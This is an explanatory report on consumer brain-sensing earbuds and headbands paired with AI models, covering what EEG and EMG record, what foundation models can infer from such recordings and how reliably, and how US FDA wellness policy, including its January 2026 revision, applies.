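# Regulatory gaps for consumer brain-sensing devices paired with AI models

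## What consumer brain-sensing devices record and which laws could apply

Consumer brain-sensing devices are headbands, headphones and earbuds with electrodes that touch the skin and record the brain's electrical activity. Companies sell them to the public as ordinary electronics, mostly to help with sleep, meditation or concentration. Software, now usually an AI model, turns the raw recording into something the wearer can understand, such as a sleep stage, a focus score or a suggestion to take a break. A smaller group of products is worn on the wrist and records the electrical activity of muscles, which the wearer can use to control glasses or a computer.

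These recordings are neural data, meaning information that comes from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, though statutes differ on what the term covers. An inference is a conclusion about the person that a model draws from data, for instance that she is tired, anxious or ill. A recording of a few millionths of a volt at the ear looks harmless, but a company that has kept it may be able to infer sensitive information from it years later, such as the state of the person's mental health, using software that did not exist when the device was bought.

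### What the electrodes pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp or in the ear. Nerve cells pass signals by small electric currents, and when many thousands of neighbouring cells are active in step, their currents add up to a voltage that an electrode on the skin can detect. *How EEG in Headphones Works* (2026), by the headphone maker Neurable, gives the scale of this voltage as microvolts, or millionths of a volt. Each electrode registers the summed activity of a broad patch of brain, blurred by the skull, so it cannot pick out a single cell. Most of the usable information is in the rhythm of this combined signal.

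Researchers sort the rhythms into frequency bands, measured in hertz (cycles per second). Delta waves, at 0.5 to 4 hertz, dominate deep sleep. Theta waves run from 4 to 8 hertz, alpha waves from 8 to 13, beta waves from 13 to 30, and gamma waves above that. Alpha is associated with relaxed wakefulness and beta with active thinking, but a band is rarely more than a clue to a state of mind. Neurable, for example, connects theta with drowsiness, creative thought and the storing of memories. These terms are not common knowledge. When the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that has worked on open data for two decades, prepared a conference stand about brain devices, its staff had to learn the vocabulary from boxes and manuals, according to *the neurotech booth at rightscon that never happened* (2026).

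A clinical cap can carry 64 or more electrodes, and a technician usually puts conductive gel under each one. The gel fills the gaps between hair, skin and metal so that more of the brain's tiny voltage reaches the amplifier. Few people would put up with this at their desk or in bed. Dry electrodes, which need no gel, are based on a 1994 design that consumer brands adopted in 2007, according to the *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, an industry survey by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The same brands also reduced the number of recording channels and the size of the hardware, which lowered signal quality.

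Poor electrode contact and interference both make it harder for consumer devices to record a clear EEG signal. A Digital Trends reviewer who tried an earlier pair of Neurable headphones had to move stray hair out of the way, then sit still while the device checked for a strong enough signal. EEG is also highly susceptible to muscle movements, eye blinks and surrounding electrical noise, according to the Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas. With 64 electrodes, software can compare channels, recognise a blink by its spread across the forehead and subtract most of it. Earbuds provide far fewer channels to compare, sit right beside the jaw muscles and record little from regions of the brain far from the ear.

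Electromyography (EMG) records the muscle signals that interfere with EEG. To move a finger, the brain sends a command down the spinal cord and along the nerves of the arm, and the muscle fibres that receive it discharge electrically. Electrodes on a wristband pick up this discharge, which is generally much stronger than any signal at the scalp and does not have to pass through the skull. The band therefore records the nervous system's commands to the hand, but it does not directly measure whether the wearer is sleepy or calm. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) that the band Meta sells with its AI glasses detects the intent to move before any movement is visible. Whether such signals from the arm count as neural data depends on the statute.

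### From electrode to score

An invented product makes it easier to follow where a recording goes and to compare how different countries' rules apply. The example earbuds are wireless, contain EEG sensors and come with a phone app that shows a focus score. The maker stores the recordings on its own servers and uses them to train its AI models. The maker promises that the basic version improves concentration, and neither the box nor the advertising mentions any illness.

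Each earbud records one channel. The electronics amplify the voltage and measure it 250 times a second, a typical rate for EEG, so wearing both earbuds for an hour of office work produces 1.8 million measurements. Filters then remove slow drift and mains hum, and the software discards stretches in which chewing or a blink obscures the rest of the signal. The cleaning is never perfect, because muscle activity overlaps in frequency with the faster brain rhythms.

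Next the software cuts the hour into windows of a few seconds and computes features, a handful of numbers that summarise each window. These are usually band powers, which measure how strongly the signal oscillates within each frequency band. Relative alpha power is the alpha power divided by the total power. People differ a good deal, so if this wearer's usual value is 0.40 and one window gives 0.30, the drop matters more than either figure. Neurable likewise compares each wearer with a personal baseline.

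Neurable describes an experiment that shows why alpha waves might be worth tracking. It flashed the words "Red" and "Yellow" on a screen in matching or clashing colours, and participants had to press a key for the colour and ignore the word. In the clashing trials they reacted more slowly and their alpha waves were weaker, especially when the words appeared over a picture of a busy marketplace. Neurable's account doesn't include the number of participants or how much weaker the alpha waves were. The experiment gives a reason to build a focus score on such features, but doesn't establish how good the score is.

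An AI model then maps the features, or sometimes the cleaned waveform, to a score. Developers train the model on labeled recordings, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. For sleep, trained technicians can supply the labels by reading an overnight recording. Focus has no comparable standard, so developers use stand-ins such as reaction time. Training also requires many recordings made in everyday conditions, including traffic noise and badly fitting headphones, and customers are the obvious source. Neurable advertises that it trained its models on EEG "collected from actual consumer use, not controlled lab conditions", and calls the collection the largest of its kind.

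The phone app ultimately displays a single number, such as 72 out of 100. Commercial devices typically estimate attention, emotional arousal, mental fatigue or the mental load of a task. Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues (2026) stress that they do not read thoughts in *Mind Your Mind*, a consumer guide by ethicists, neuroscientists and a lawyer. The displayed number does not show how accurate the estimates are or what else a model could extract from the same recording.

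The recording can stay on the user's phone or go to the cloud. The sensors in Neurable's earlier headphones sent 12 channels of EEG to the app, which did the signal processing and AI analysis, according to Engadget's *Neurable's brainwave-tracking Master & Dynamic headphones*. For its newest model, Neurable processes the data in the cloud and keeps it for up to 18 months, though users can demand deletion at any time, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026). Users can also export their EEG band data as a spreadsheet file and use it in their own AI projects.

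Once recordings are on a company's servers, the company can reuse them at little cost. Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of its customers' recordings, according to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026). Lyreskog and colleagues advise buyers to watch for phrases such as "to improve our services" or "for algorithm training" where the company offers no separate choice. An hour at a desk with the example earbuds produces a waveform, a table of band powers, a series of scores and, after training, a slightly altered model. A right to delete the waveform does not automatically cover the band powers, the scores or the model.

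### The market in late 2026

In the best available count, the Centre for Future Generations found 271 companies worldwide that work only on neurotechnology. Of these, 153 make products for consumers and 118 for medicine. All but 16 of the consumer firms were founded in 2011 or later, and the largest group, with 52 firms, sells wellness and fitness devices. Nearly 64% of the consumer firms rely on EEG. Others stimulate nerves with weak currents or use light to track oxygen in the brain's blood supply, and about 2% use EMG.

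The count leaves out companies that earn most of their money elsewhere, such as Meta, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to how many people may end up wearing an EMG band. The Centre also suspects that it missed firms in Asia because of language barriers. The total of 153 companies doesn't show how many devices they have sold.

Muse is the most familiar of the headbands. The current model, the Muse S Athena, cost $474 when Jones tried it in June (*I tested the Muse Sleep Headband*, 2026). It is meant to improve sleep as well as monitor it. In February 2026, NextSense launched its Smartbuds, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as the first wireless earbuds with built-in EEG sensors. They play sounds intended to guide the brain into deeper sleep. Muse also adjusts its audio to the wearer's brainwaves, so both products are meant to influence the brain state they measure.

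The Neurable One, a $499 pair of over-ear headphones, followed at the start of October. It has 12 EEG sensors and gives feedback on focus and fatigue (White, 2026, *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift*). It takes readings whenever the owner is wearing it, while its predecessors recorded only during sessions that users started (Pero, 2026, *Neurable’s Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*). This gives the owner a longer record and the company much more data. Neurable has also developed a gaming headset with HyperX, an HP brand, and Barr (2026) tested the headset in *I Let a Brain-Scanning Headset ‘Prime’ My Focus*. Another new device, the Atlas 1.0, sits behind the ear and measures stress, attention and energy. It also costs $499, and its first batch sold out, TechRadar reported in *Atlas promises 'a new generation of brain wearable'*.

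Meta's wristband, the Neural Band, is an EMG device. In January 2026 the company showed a trial version, built with the navigation firm Garmin, that operates a car's entertainment system. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that users in an early-access programme can write WhatsApp messages by moving a finger across any surface.

### Three legal questions

Medical device law, backed by general product safety law, determines whether a company may sell the product and what it may promise. How the law applies depends largely on the product's intended use, meaning what the maker says or shows it is for. The Centre for Future Generations notes that consumer firms can skip clinical trials as long as they make no medical claims, and Neurable accordingly presents its headphones as a non-medical device. Yet Engadget reports that the company also hopes EEG in everyday devices will one day reveal Alzheimer's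 disease or attention disorders before people know they have them. If the maker of the example earbuds printed "spots early signs of dementia" on the box, the product would move into another legal category even if its hardware stayed the same.

Privacy and data protection law governs how the company may collect, store, share and reuse the recordings. Consumer protection law covers whether the company told its customers the truth. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so several agencies and statutes each cover a part, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. Federal confidentiality rules for medical records generally do not bind a manufacturer that sells directly to the public, with no hospital or insurer involved. So the example earbuds could be legal to sell even if their maker breaks the law by training a model on the recordings,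 and the reverse is also possible.

The remaining question is whether anyone may draw the inference or act on it. Some AI laws restrict particular inferences in particular places, and employment, insurance and anti-discrimination law may limit what people do with the result. None of these laws is specific to brain recordings, and their coverage is patchy. Contracts do not close these gaps either. Davis Wright Tremaine found no major provider whose terms explicitly forbid using a device's outputs in hiring, insurance or diagnosis. Its lawyers add that labeling a focus score "not a medical diagnosis" does not stop an employer from requesting the score, or a court from demanding it in a custody dispute. If an employer asks staff who own the example earbuds to send in their weekly scores, and they comply, the maker has sold a lawful product and passed on no data, so a rule that binds only the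 maker would not cover how the employer uses the scores.

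## What AI models can infer from consumer brain recordings

A law on brain recordings can cover the waveform, the numbers that software computes from it, or the conclusions that a model draws about the person. Which of these it should cover depends on what models can infer and how often they are wrong. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data leakage, where someone obtains the recording, from inference leakage, where someone uses it to learn more than the device's task requires. The example earbuds' focus score requires only an estimate of attention. It is inference leakage if the maker can also tell from the same signal who is wearing the earbuds, or that the wearer is ill, even if the recording never leaves the company's servers.

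Much of the evidence comes from equipment that no consumer owns, including the many-electrode caps used in research and clinical EEG. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain and needs a hospital scanner, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields in a shielded room. Implants record from inside the skull. The most striking results come from implants and fMRI. *Mental privacy* (Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, 2025) cites an implant that decoded paralysed patients' attempted speech with up to 97.5% accuracy, and an fMRI decoder that recovered the meaning of stories people had heard. Neither result carries over to earbuds, whose signal is far coarser.

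### How developers train a brain foundation model

Older EEG models do one job each and learn it from labeled recordings. For a seizure detector, neurologists have to mark every stretch of a recording as "seizure" or "non-seizure". *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts may spend days searching recordings for a few seconds of relevant activity. Each new task needs new labels. Developers of a brain foundation model instead train it first on a large collection of unlabeled recordings, then adapt it to particular tasks.

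In the first stage, pretraining, software hides parts of a recording, the model predicts the missing parts from the rest, and training adjusts the model to reduce the error. Pretraining uses no labels for seizures or sleep stages. To predict the missing parts well, the model has to learn regularities such as how long a rhythm lasts and how activity at one electrode relates to activity at the next.

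Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026), in *BrainCodes*, trained a small model of this kind on about 820 hours of EEG from 1,131 children and adolescents wearing 128-electrode caps. A separate program first turns each channel into codes from a vocabulary of 256 entries, much as a language model's software splits text into word pieces. Training then hides blocks covering 20 to 80% of a channel, and the model gives every possible code a probability at each hidden position. The main error is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for the correct code. This error is about 5.5 if the model gives every code the same probability, 1/256, and about 0.7 if it gives the correct code a probability of one half.

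Developers then adapt the pretrained model by adding a small output layer and training it on labeled examples. They either freeze the pretrained part or adjust the whole model, which they call fine-tuning. This stage can need very little data. Hanley and colleagues report that the BrainWave model learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease from five labeled examples, and to recognize attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in children from fewer than ten. If that also worked on consumer recordings, the maker of the example earbuds would need only a handful of diagnosed volunteers to adapt a model pretrained on its customers' data to detect dementia.

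### What pretraining adds

Larger comparisons suggest that the five-example result is an exception. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 foundation models and 57 tasks. By its count, *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) covered four foundation models and *EEG-FM-Bench* (2025) covered seven. In the 2026 benchmark, foundation models beat strong conventional models on most tasks. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Chen and colleagues also trained ten of the models from scratch on the same labels. The pretrained versions scored 8.2 percentage points higher on average with all the labels, but only 0.4 points higher with 2% of them, so pretraining helped least when labels were scarce.

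Foundation models perform worse when their pretrained part is frozen instead of fine-tuned. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most foundation models beat two small task-specific networks after fine-tuning, but when they were frozen, only five beat the better of the two networks.

In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) compared 23 pretrained models, kept frozen, with untrained copies on 34 datasets. They used Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pretraining raised the score by 0.162 for sleep stages, 0.105 for clinical tasks and 0.029 for imagined movements. It did not raise the score for the brain's brief response to a single event, such as a flash. When the classifiers received conventional measurements, chiefly the strength of each frequency, along with the models' outputs, the average gain from pretraining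 across all five main groups of tasks fell from 0.070 to 0.002.

The researchers then scrambled the training recordings, keeping the strength of each frequency but removing the timing of events. A model pretrained on scrambled EEG did as well on real EEG as one pretrained on the originals (0.349 against 0.347), so these models seem to learn mostly rhythm. Sleep and many illnesses change the brain's rhythms for minutes or hours, whereas a word or an intention to move lasts about a second, and its timing matters.

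A company that deleted every waveform but kept a detailed table of the strength of each frequency would still have most of the information that current foundation models contribute to inferences about sleep and illness.

When Chen and colleagues increased one model's pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours, its average score on people absent from the task's training data rose by 4.2 points. Larger models were not consistently better. A company that wants a better model therefore has more reason to collect recordings than to add parameters. Interaxon took roughly 50,000 hours of recordings from Muse customers, more than the largest amount in this experiment, though with far fewer electrodes.

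### Reading the accuracy figures

An accuracy figure means little unless readers know the chance level and whether the test subjects were also in the training data. Developers often cut everyone's recordings into short pieces and divide the pieces at random between training and test sets, so the same people appear in both. EEG differs so much from person to person that a model can learn to identify each person and output the label attached to them in training. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, warns of this problem in studies of disease. In *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier for EEG-like data from 30 subjects was 97% accurate with a random split, but 71% accurate when tested only on people who were not in the training data.

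Two studies from October and November 2026 reached very different results. *BrainPhone* (Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues, 2026) examined what an ordinary app could learn from the raw signal of a consumer headset, the 14-electrode Emotiv Epoc X, while the wearer spoke or listened to digits. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (Adeika and Osuagwu, 2026) tested whether decoders could identify the word or phrase a person was silently imagining. It used three public sets of research recordings and kept training and test data strictly separate.

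| Target | Device | People | Accuracy | Chance | Tested on new people? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stage (6 classes) | In-ear EEG | 10 | 52.5% | 16.7% | Yes | Avramidis and colleagues |
| Imagined movement (3) | Muse headband | 19 | 58.9% | 33.3% | Yes | Avramidis and colleagues |
| Speaking or pausing | Emotiv headset | 20 | 88.6% | 50% | No, but new utterances | Mandal and colleagues |
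| Digit spoken aloud | Emotiv headset | 20 | 87.9% | 10% | No | Mandal and colleagues |
| Digit heard | Emotiv headset | 20 | 86.2% | 10% | No | Mandal and colleagues |
| Wearer's gender | Emotiv headset | 16 | 95.0% | 50% | No | Mandal and colleagues |
| Wearer's identity | Emotiv headset | 20 | 90.9% | 5% | No, same-day recordings | Mandal and colleagues |
| Imagined phrase (5) | Research EEG | 15 | 31.5% | 20% | No | Adeika and Osuagwu |
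| Imagined phrase (5) | Research EEG | 15 | 20.6% | 20% | Yes | Adeika and Osuagwu |

### Sleep, focus and emotion

Sleep is the best-supported inference because it rests on technicians' labels. The in-ear sensor result of 52.5% across six classes is still modest, and it comes from only ten people. Avramidis and colleagues also deleted electrode channels from research recordings and found that their model kept 91% of its performance with four electrodes left. This is encouraging for earbud makers, but deleting channels from a good recording does not reproduce the loose contacts and jaw movements that occur during a real night's sleep.

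There is less evidence for focus scores. Avramidis and colleagues included a Muse dataset that covers three mental states. It has 296 four-second samples from four people, about 20 minutes of signal in total. Their model tied with a competitor on this dataset, but four people are too few to tell whether a focus score works for other people.

A score can also be accurate on its test without measuring what it is named for. If volunteers relax for ten minutes and then do mental arithmetic for ten, the signal drifts as the electrodes settle and the volunteers tire. A classifier can then separate the two blocks by the drift alone. For this reason, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends dividing the data by session, block or person.

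Adeika and Osuagwu found a similar problem in a decoder that distinguished imagining a word from resting. In people it had not been trained on, its accuracy was about 61%, compared with 50% by chance. But it was just as likely to detect "imagining" in the seconds before the imagining began, when participants saw and heard the word and got ready to say it. The decoder was detecting that something had happened since the rest period. A focus score that rises whenever someone sits down at a screen could have the same fault, and the wearer would have no way to notice. To rule it out, a maker would have to compare the score with an independent measure of attention, in new people and on different days.

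Researchers also cannot check emotion labels directly, so they usually rely on the volunteer's own rating or on the emotion a film clip was supposed to produce. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write that consumer headsets can decode happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise with satisfactory accuracy, though with considerable variation between individuals. None of the three consumer datasets that Avramidis and colleagues used covers emotion, so their results are not evidence for or against this claim.

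### Illness

Most evidence on detecting illness comes from clinical EEG, as with BrainWave. For consumer hardware, Mandal and colleagues list an earlier study, by two of them, that reported detecting epilepsy with 82 to 94% accuracy from a single-electrode headset. Predicting mental health is harder. The *EEG Foundation Challenge*, a research competition, asked entrants to predict measures of mental health from the EEG of more than 3,000 people, recorded with 128 electrodes. Researchers still treat this as an open problem even with that much equipment, so a claim to do it with two earbuds needs strong evidence.

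### Identity

Recognising a person is easier than reading a state of mind, because recognition relies on the individual differences that make other inferences less accurate. Mandal and colleagues identified the correct wearer out of 20 in 90.9% of cases. However, they recorded each person on only one day, so the classifier may have partly relied on how the headset was positioned that day.

Compressed brain recordings can still reveal personal traits and identity. In *NeuroPriv* (2026), a privacy study aimed at wearable EEG, compact features that gave 78.8% accuracy on a cognitive task could also be used to predict gender (85.8%), age (78.9%) and identity (69.2%). *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that a foundation model produces from a recording. An attacker who already had labeled recordings of the same people could often match an embedding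 to its owner. The tests did not show that an attacker could identify people outside that reference set or reconstruct the waveform. Removing names from a dataset is therefore weak protection against a company that has other recordings linked to the same customers' accounts, though it protects much better against a stranger who has none.

Adding noise is the obvious way to protect brain recordings, but it can remove most of the information in them. In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, Sadiq and Toorani (2026) address the concern that clinical EEG may contain sensitive information about patients even without their names. They summarised the recordings of 17 patients as 363 numbers each and added noise under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a released result barely depends on any one person's data. Even at the weakest of the six privacy settings they tried,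 the correlation between the noisy numbers and the originals was only 0.07. This is close to what we should expect, because they released a separate row for every patient, and a row that barely depends on a patient's data can't reveal much about that patient. They did not try to re-identify anyone, so the study shows how much information the noise removes but not how large the privacy risk was without it.

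### Speech and images

The digit results in *BrainPhone* look alarming but are hard to interpret because of how the classifier was tested. Mandal and colleagues treated each moment of the signal as a separate example. One spoken digit supplied 119 moments, about eight milliseconds apart, and the random split put roughly 95 of them into training and 24 into the test. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising that particular utterance, without learning what "seven" looks like in general. The gender and identity tests used the same kind of split.

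Muscle activity also complicates the results. Mandal and colleagues accept that the speaking results almost certainly include signals from the face and jaw, and they cite the listening results, where nobody moved their lips, as evidence of something beyond muscle. But the listening test mixed moments from the same stimulus in the same way. Their speech detector is more convincing because they tested it on utterances it had not trained on. An app with access to the raw signal can probably tell when the wearer is talking, without permission to use the microphone, but it remains unproven whether the app can tell what the wearer is saying.

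Decoders perform much worse on silent speech, even with research equipment. Adeika and Osuagwu trained a decoder on one person and tested it on another, for 482 ordered pairs of people, and no pair beat chance after they corrected for multiple comparisons. When they trained and tested on the same person, accuracy on five phrases reached 31.5%, but this small effect failed a check for muscle and other artifacts. The leading entries in a 2020 competition had a reported accuracy of 82.6% on the same recordings. In a later comparison, five models, two of them foundation models, reached 26 to 30%.

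How well AI models can reconstruct pictures from brain data depends heavily on how the data was recorded. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) reviewed attempts to reconstruct pictures that people imagine. Every reconstruction that researchers had scored against an actual image came from fMRI rather than EEG. Modern image generators also produce sharp, plausible pictures from any input, and researchers have obtained convincing "reconstructions" from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and selecting the best. Pictures that a person is actually looking at are easier to reconstruct. Sun and colleagues cite work that classified and reconstructed them from EEG with few electrodes, and they think it brings everyday use close. One track of Meta's *EEG/EMG Foundation Challenge 2026* sets the narrower task of retrieval, or picking the right picture from a set of candidates.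 Success at this task would not show that a model can reconstruct an unknown picture from brain data.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the maker of the example earbuds adds a warning for epilepsy. In a trial with equal numbers of volunteers with and without epilepsy, the model classifies 90% of each group correctly, which is within the range reported for the single-electrode headset. Of every 100 volunteers it flags, 90 have epilepsy.

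Now 100,000 customers switch the feature on, and assume for illustration that 1% of them, or 1,000 people, have epilepsy. The model flags 900 of these. It also flags 10% of the other 99,000, which is 9,900 people. Out of 10,800 warnings, 900 are right, or about 8%. In general, the share of warnings that are right is

*s*·*p* / (*s*·*p* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of users who have the condition, *s* the share of ill people whom the model flags, and *t* the share of healthy people whom it correctly leaves alone. The model is still 90% accurate overall. A program that told every customer "no epilepsy" would be 99% accurate and useless.

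If accuracy on new people dropped to 71%, as in the validation example with 30 subjects, only 2.4% of the warnings would be right. Repeating the test every night is of limited help, because a healthy person with unusual brain rhythms may trigger the warning each time.

The same problem can arise without a rare disease when a classifier is tested only on cooperative volunteers. The participants in *BrainPhone* spoke only digits, and the classifier cannot label a word as "not a digit". If one word in a hundred of an ordinary conversation were a digit, the classifier would also label the other 99 as digits, so 99% of its output would be wrong even if it never mistook one digit for another.

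### The dispute over mental privacy

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that neurotechnology is already eroding the boundary between mental activity and data. They write that consumer devices can infer "inner language, attention, emotion, sexual orientation and arousal", and want lawmakers to act on credible evidence of serious or irreversible harm without waiting for certainty. They also warn against alarmism. Lyreskog and colleagues tell buyers that the devices do not read thoughts, and the stricter tests of 2026 mostly support this. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste cite no experiment in which a consumer headset inferred inner language or sexual orientation, and Adeika and Osuagwu could not transfer imagined-speech decoding from one person to another even with research equipment.

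The sceptical results also have limits. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues added labels to the pretraining, the same kind of model learned information about imagined movements that it had missed with gap-filling alone, so the signal contained more than the earlier models had extracted. Adeika and Osuagwu found that the number of examples per phrase was the only variable that matched the ranking of their three datasets, and they recommend larger datasets over further work on models. A company with years of stored recordings is well placed to benefit from both findings, so the failures of current models are a poor reason to let it keep those recordings indefinitely.

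The two camps also worry about different harms. A model that decodes brain recordings poorly keeps a person's thoughts private, but it can also wrongly flag a customer for epilepsy or give an employee a focus score that reflects a loose earbud. An accuracy rule would cover these errors, which a rule against revealing true facts about someone's mind would miss, but it would not stop a company from correctly matching an anonymous recording to the person it came from.

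## The FDA's general wellness policy and the 2026 revision

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, so anyone who wants to sell brain-sensing earbuds there needs to know whether the earbuds count as medical devices. For most consumer products, that depends on a short FDA guidance document about general wellness products, which are low-risk products intended only for general health or a healthy lifestyle. *General Wellness* (2019) set out the policy until 6 January 2026, when the FDA replaced it with a version that covers wearable sensors in more detail. Under both versions, a product's status depends mostly on what its maker says it is for.

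### What the law counts as a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, or "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Read literally, the second part covers dumbbells, and probably also earbuds marketed as improving concentration.

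The FDA determines a product's intended use from its labelling, advertising, app screens and functions. European law has a similar test of intended purpose. The Centre for Future Generations' *Introducing "Neurotech between wellness and medicine"* gives the example of a device that "helps you relax", which a company may sell as a consumer product. The same device needs medical certification if the company claims that it treats anxiety.

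Congress narrowed the US definition in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. Section 520(o)(1)(B) now excludes software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. This exclusion can cover an app that shows a focus score, but not the earbuds, because their electrodes and amplifier are hardware.

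For the hardware, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, choosing not to apply rules it could apply. The agency states that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with device law. The FDA therefore does not have to decide whether the example earbuds are a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) makes the same distinction between software and hardware. The statute excludes software for a healthy lifestyle from the device definition, while lifestyle hardware and any wellness product whose claims refer to a chronic disease depend on enforcement discretion.

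The distinction would matter if the FDA decided to be stricter. Only Congress can widen the definition of a device to include lifestyle software again, but the FDA could end its leniency toward the earbuds by rewriting its guidance, which binds neither the agency nor the public and gives makers no rights.

### Wellness intent and low risk

A maker can meet the test of wellness intent in two ways. The first is to make claims about general health that mention no disease. The FDA accepts claims about weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep and sexual function, and its examples include improving concentration, multitasking and decision-making. The second is to mention a chronic disease, if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps with it and the claim is suitably cautious, such as saying that the product "may help living well with" the disease.

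The product must also be low risk. It fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as a laser, that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. Electrodes that rest in the ear have none of these features. A product that electrically stimulates the nervous system to improve memory fails because of the current, even though improving memory is a wellness claim. Software that plays relaxing music passes, so earbuds that play sounds to deepen sleep probably do too, although, like the stimulator, they aim to change brain activity.

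The FDA also recommends that makers ask whether it already regulates products of the same type. This is a problem for EEG products because the FDA already regulates electroencephalographs. The eCFR's *Neurological Diagnostic Devices*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an electroencephalograph as a device that records the electrical activity of a patient's brain through two or more electrodes on the head, and places it in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. In the guidance, the FDA refuses wellness status to external penile rigidity devices because it actively regulates them in class II.

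EEG earbuds could fail to qualify as general wellness products by the same reasoning, but the FDA's treatment of blood pressure suggests otherwise. The agency still regulates medical blood pressure monitors, yet since January 2026 it has accepted that a wristband can measure blood pressure for wellness. In the guidance, the FDA has not addressed whether a device can measure EEG for wellness too.

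### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its first final version of *General Wellness* (2016) five months before the Cures Act changed the definition of a device. The 2019 version aligned the policy with the Act. The 2026 version keeps both tests and adds three worked examples and rules on sensors and notifications.

The revision followed a dispute between the FDA and the fitness wearable maker Whoop over Whoop's blood pressure feature, according to RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*. In a mid-2025 warning letter, the FDA argued that products that estimate blood pressure are medical devices because blood pressure is inherently linked to conditions such as hypertension. The law firm Covington describes the January text as a departure from that position. The statute did not change in between, which shows how quickly the FDA can change its use of enforcement discretion,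 in this case in the makers' favour.

A product that uses non-invasive sensing to "estimate, infer, or output physiologic parameters" can now qualify if its outputs serve only wellness purposes and it meets six conditions:

1. It does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
2. It involves no technology that may endanger users or others without specific regulatory controls.
3. Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition.
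4. Its maker does not intend it as a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorised.
5. Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
6. It shows no values that mimic those used clinically, unless the maker has validated them.

Such a product may show values, ranges, trends and personal baselines, and may relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. The FDA also lists what the maker must keep out of the labelling, advertising, screens and functions:

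- references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds
- alerts that recommend or require specific clinical action
- guidance on treatment
- claims of clinical accuracy, medical grade or equivalence to an authorised device
- statements that the product is for diagnosing, screening, monitoring or managing a disease.

The rule on notifications is also new. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* recounts that the 2019 version did not cover them and that the FDA had sent warning letters treating alerts as evidence of a diagnostic purpose, including one to Owlet Baby Care in 2021. A wellness product may now tell its user that seeing a health professional could help. The message may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, or give a clinical threshold, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. The product also may not send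 ongoing alerts for managing a disease.

At an FDA town hall on the revision, officials used heart rate as an example. Doctors commonly use 100 beats per minute at rest as the threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A wellness product may send its message at exactly that threshold, as long as the message leaves out the number and the name of the condition. Officials also allow thresholds based on what is typical for the individual user.

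The maker of the example earbuds could use this rule. Its app might report that the wearer's brain rhythms had differed from her usual pattern for several days and suggest that she ask a doctor if this was unexpected. The maker would not have to tell her which illness might be responsible or how often such messages reflect a real health problem. If the message came from a model trained to detect epilepsy, the FDA could reasonably call that screening, which the policy excludes. A message based only on her baseline is easier to defend, though possibly even less informative.

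### Whether a focus score is a physiologic parameter

The 2026 text does not mention EEG or brain activity. It mentions mental states mostly as things a product may claim to improve, such as concentration. The FDA's examples of physiologic parameters are blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose and heart rate variability, and it gives no definition that would settle whether attention is one.

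Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5050* reproduces an older FDA rule on biofeedback devices, which let a patient see or hear a bodily signal in order to learn to control it. The rule lists "brain alpha wave activity" as a physiological parameter, along with muscle activity and skin temperature, so the alpha power that software computes from the earbuds' signal is very likely a physiologic parameter.

A focus score is a conclusion about the wearer's mind drawn from that parameter. The words "estimate, infer, or output" are broad, but the inferred value must still be physiologic, and most people would call attention psychological. A stress score fits better because the FDA names stress as something a product may relate its readings to. A cautious maker would assume that the six conditions apply to both scores, because the earbuds have to sense a physiologic parameter to produce either.

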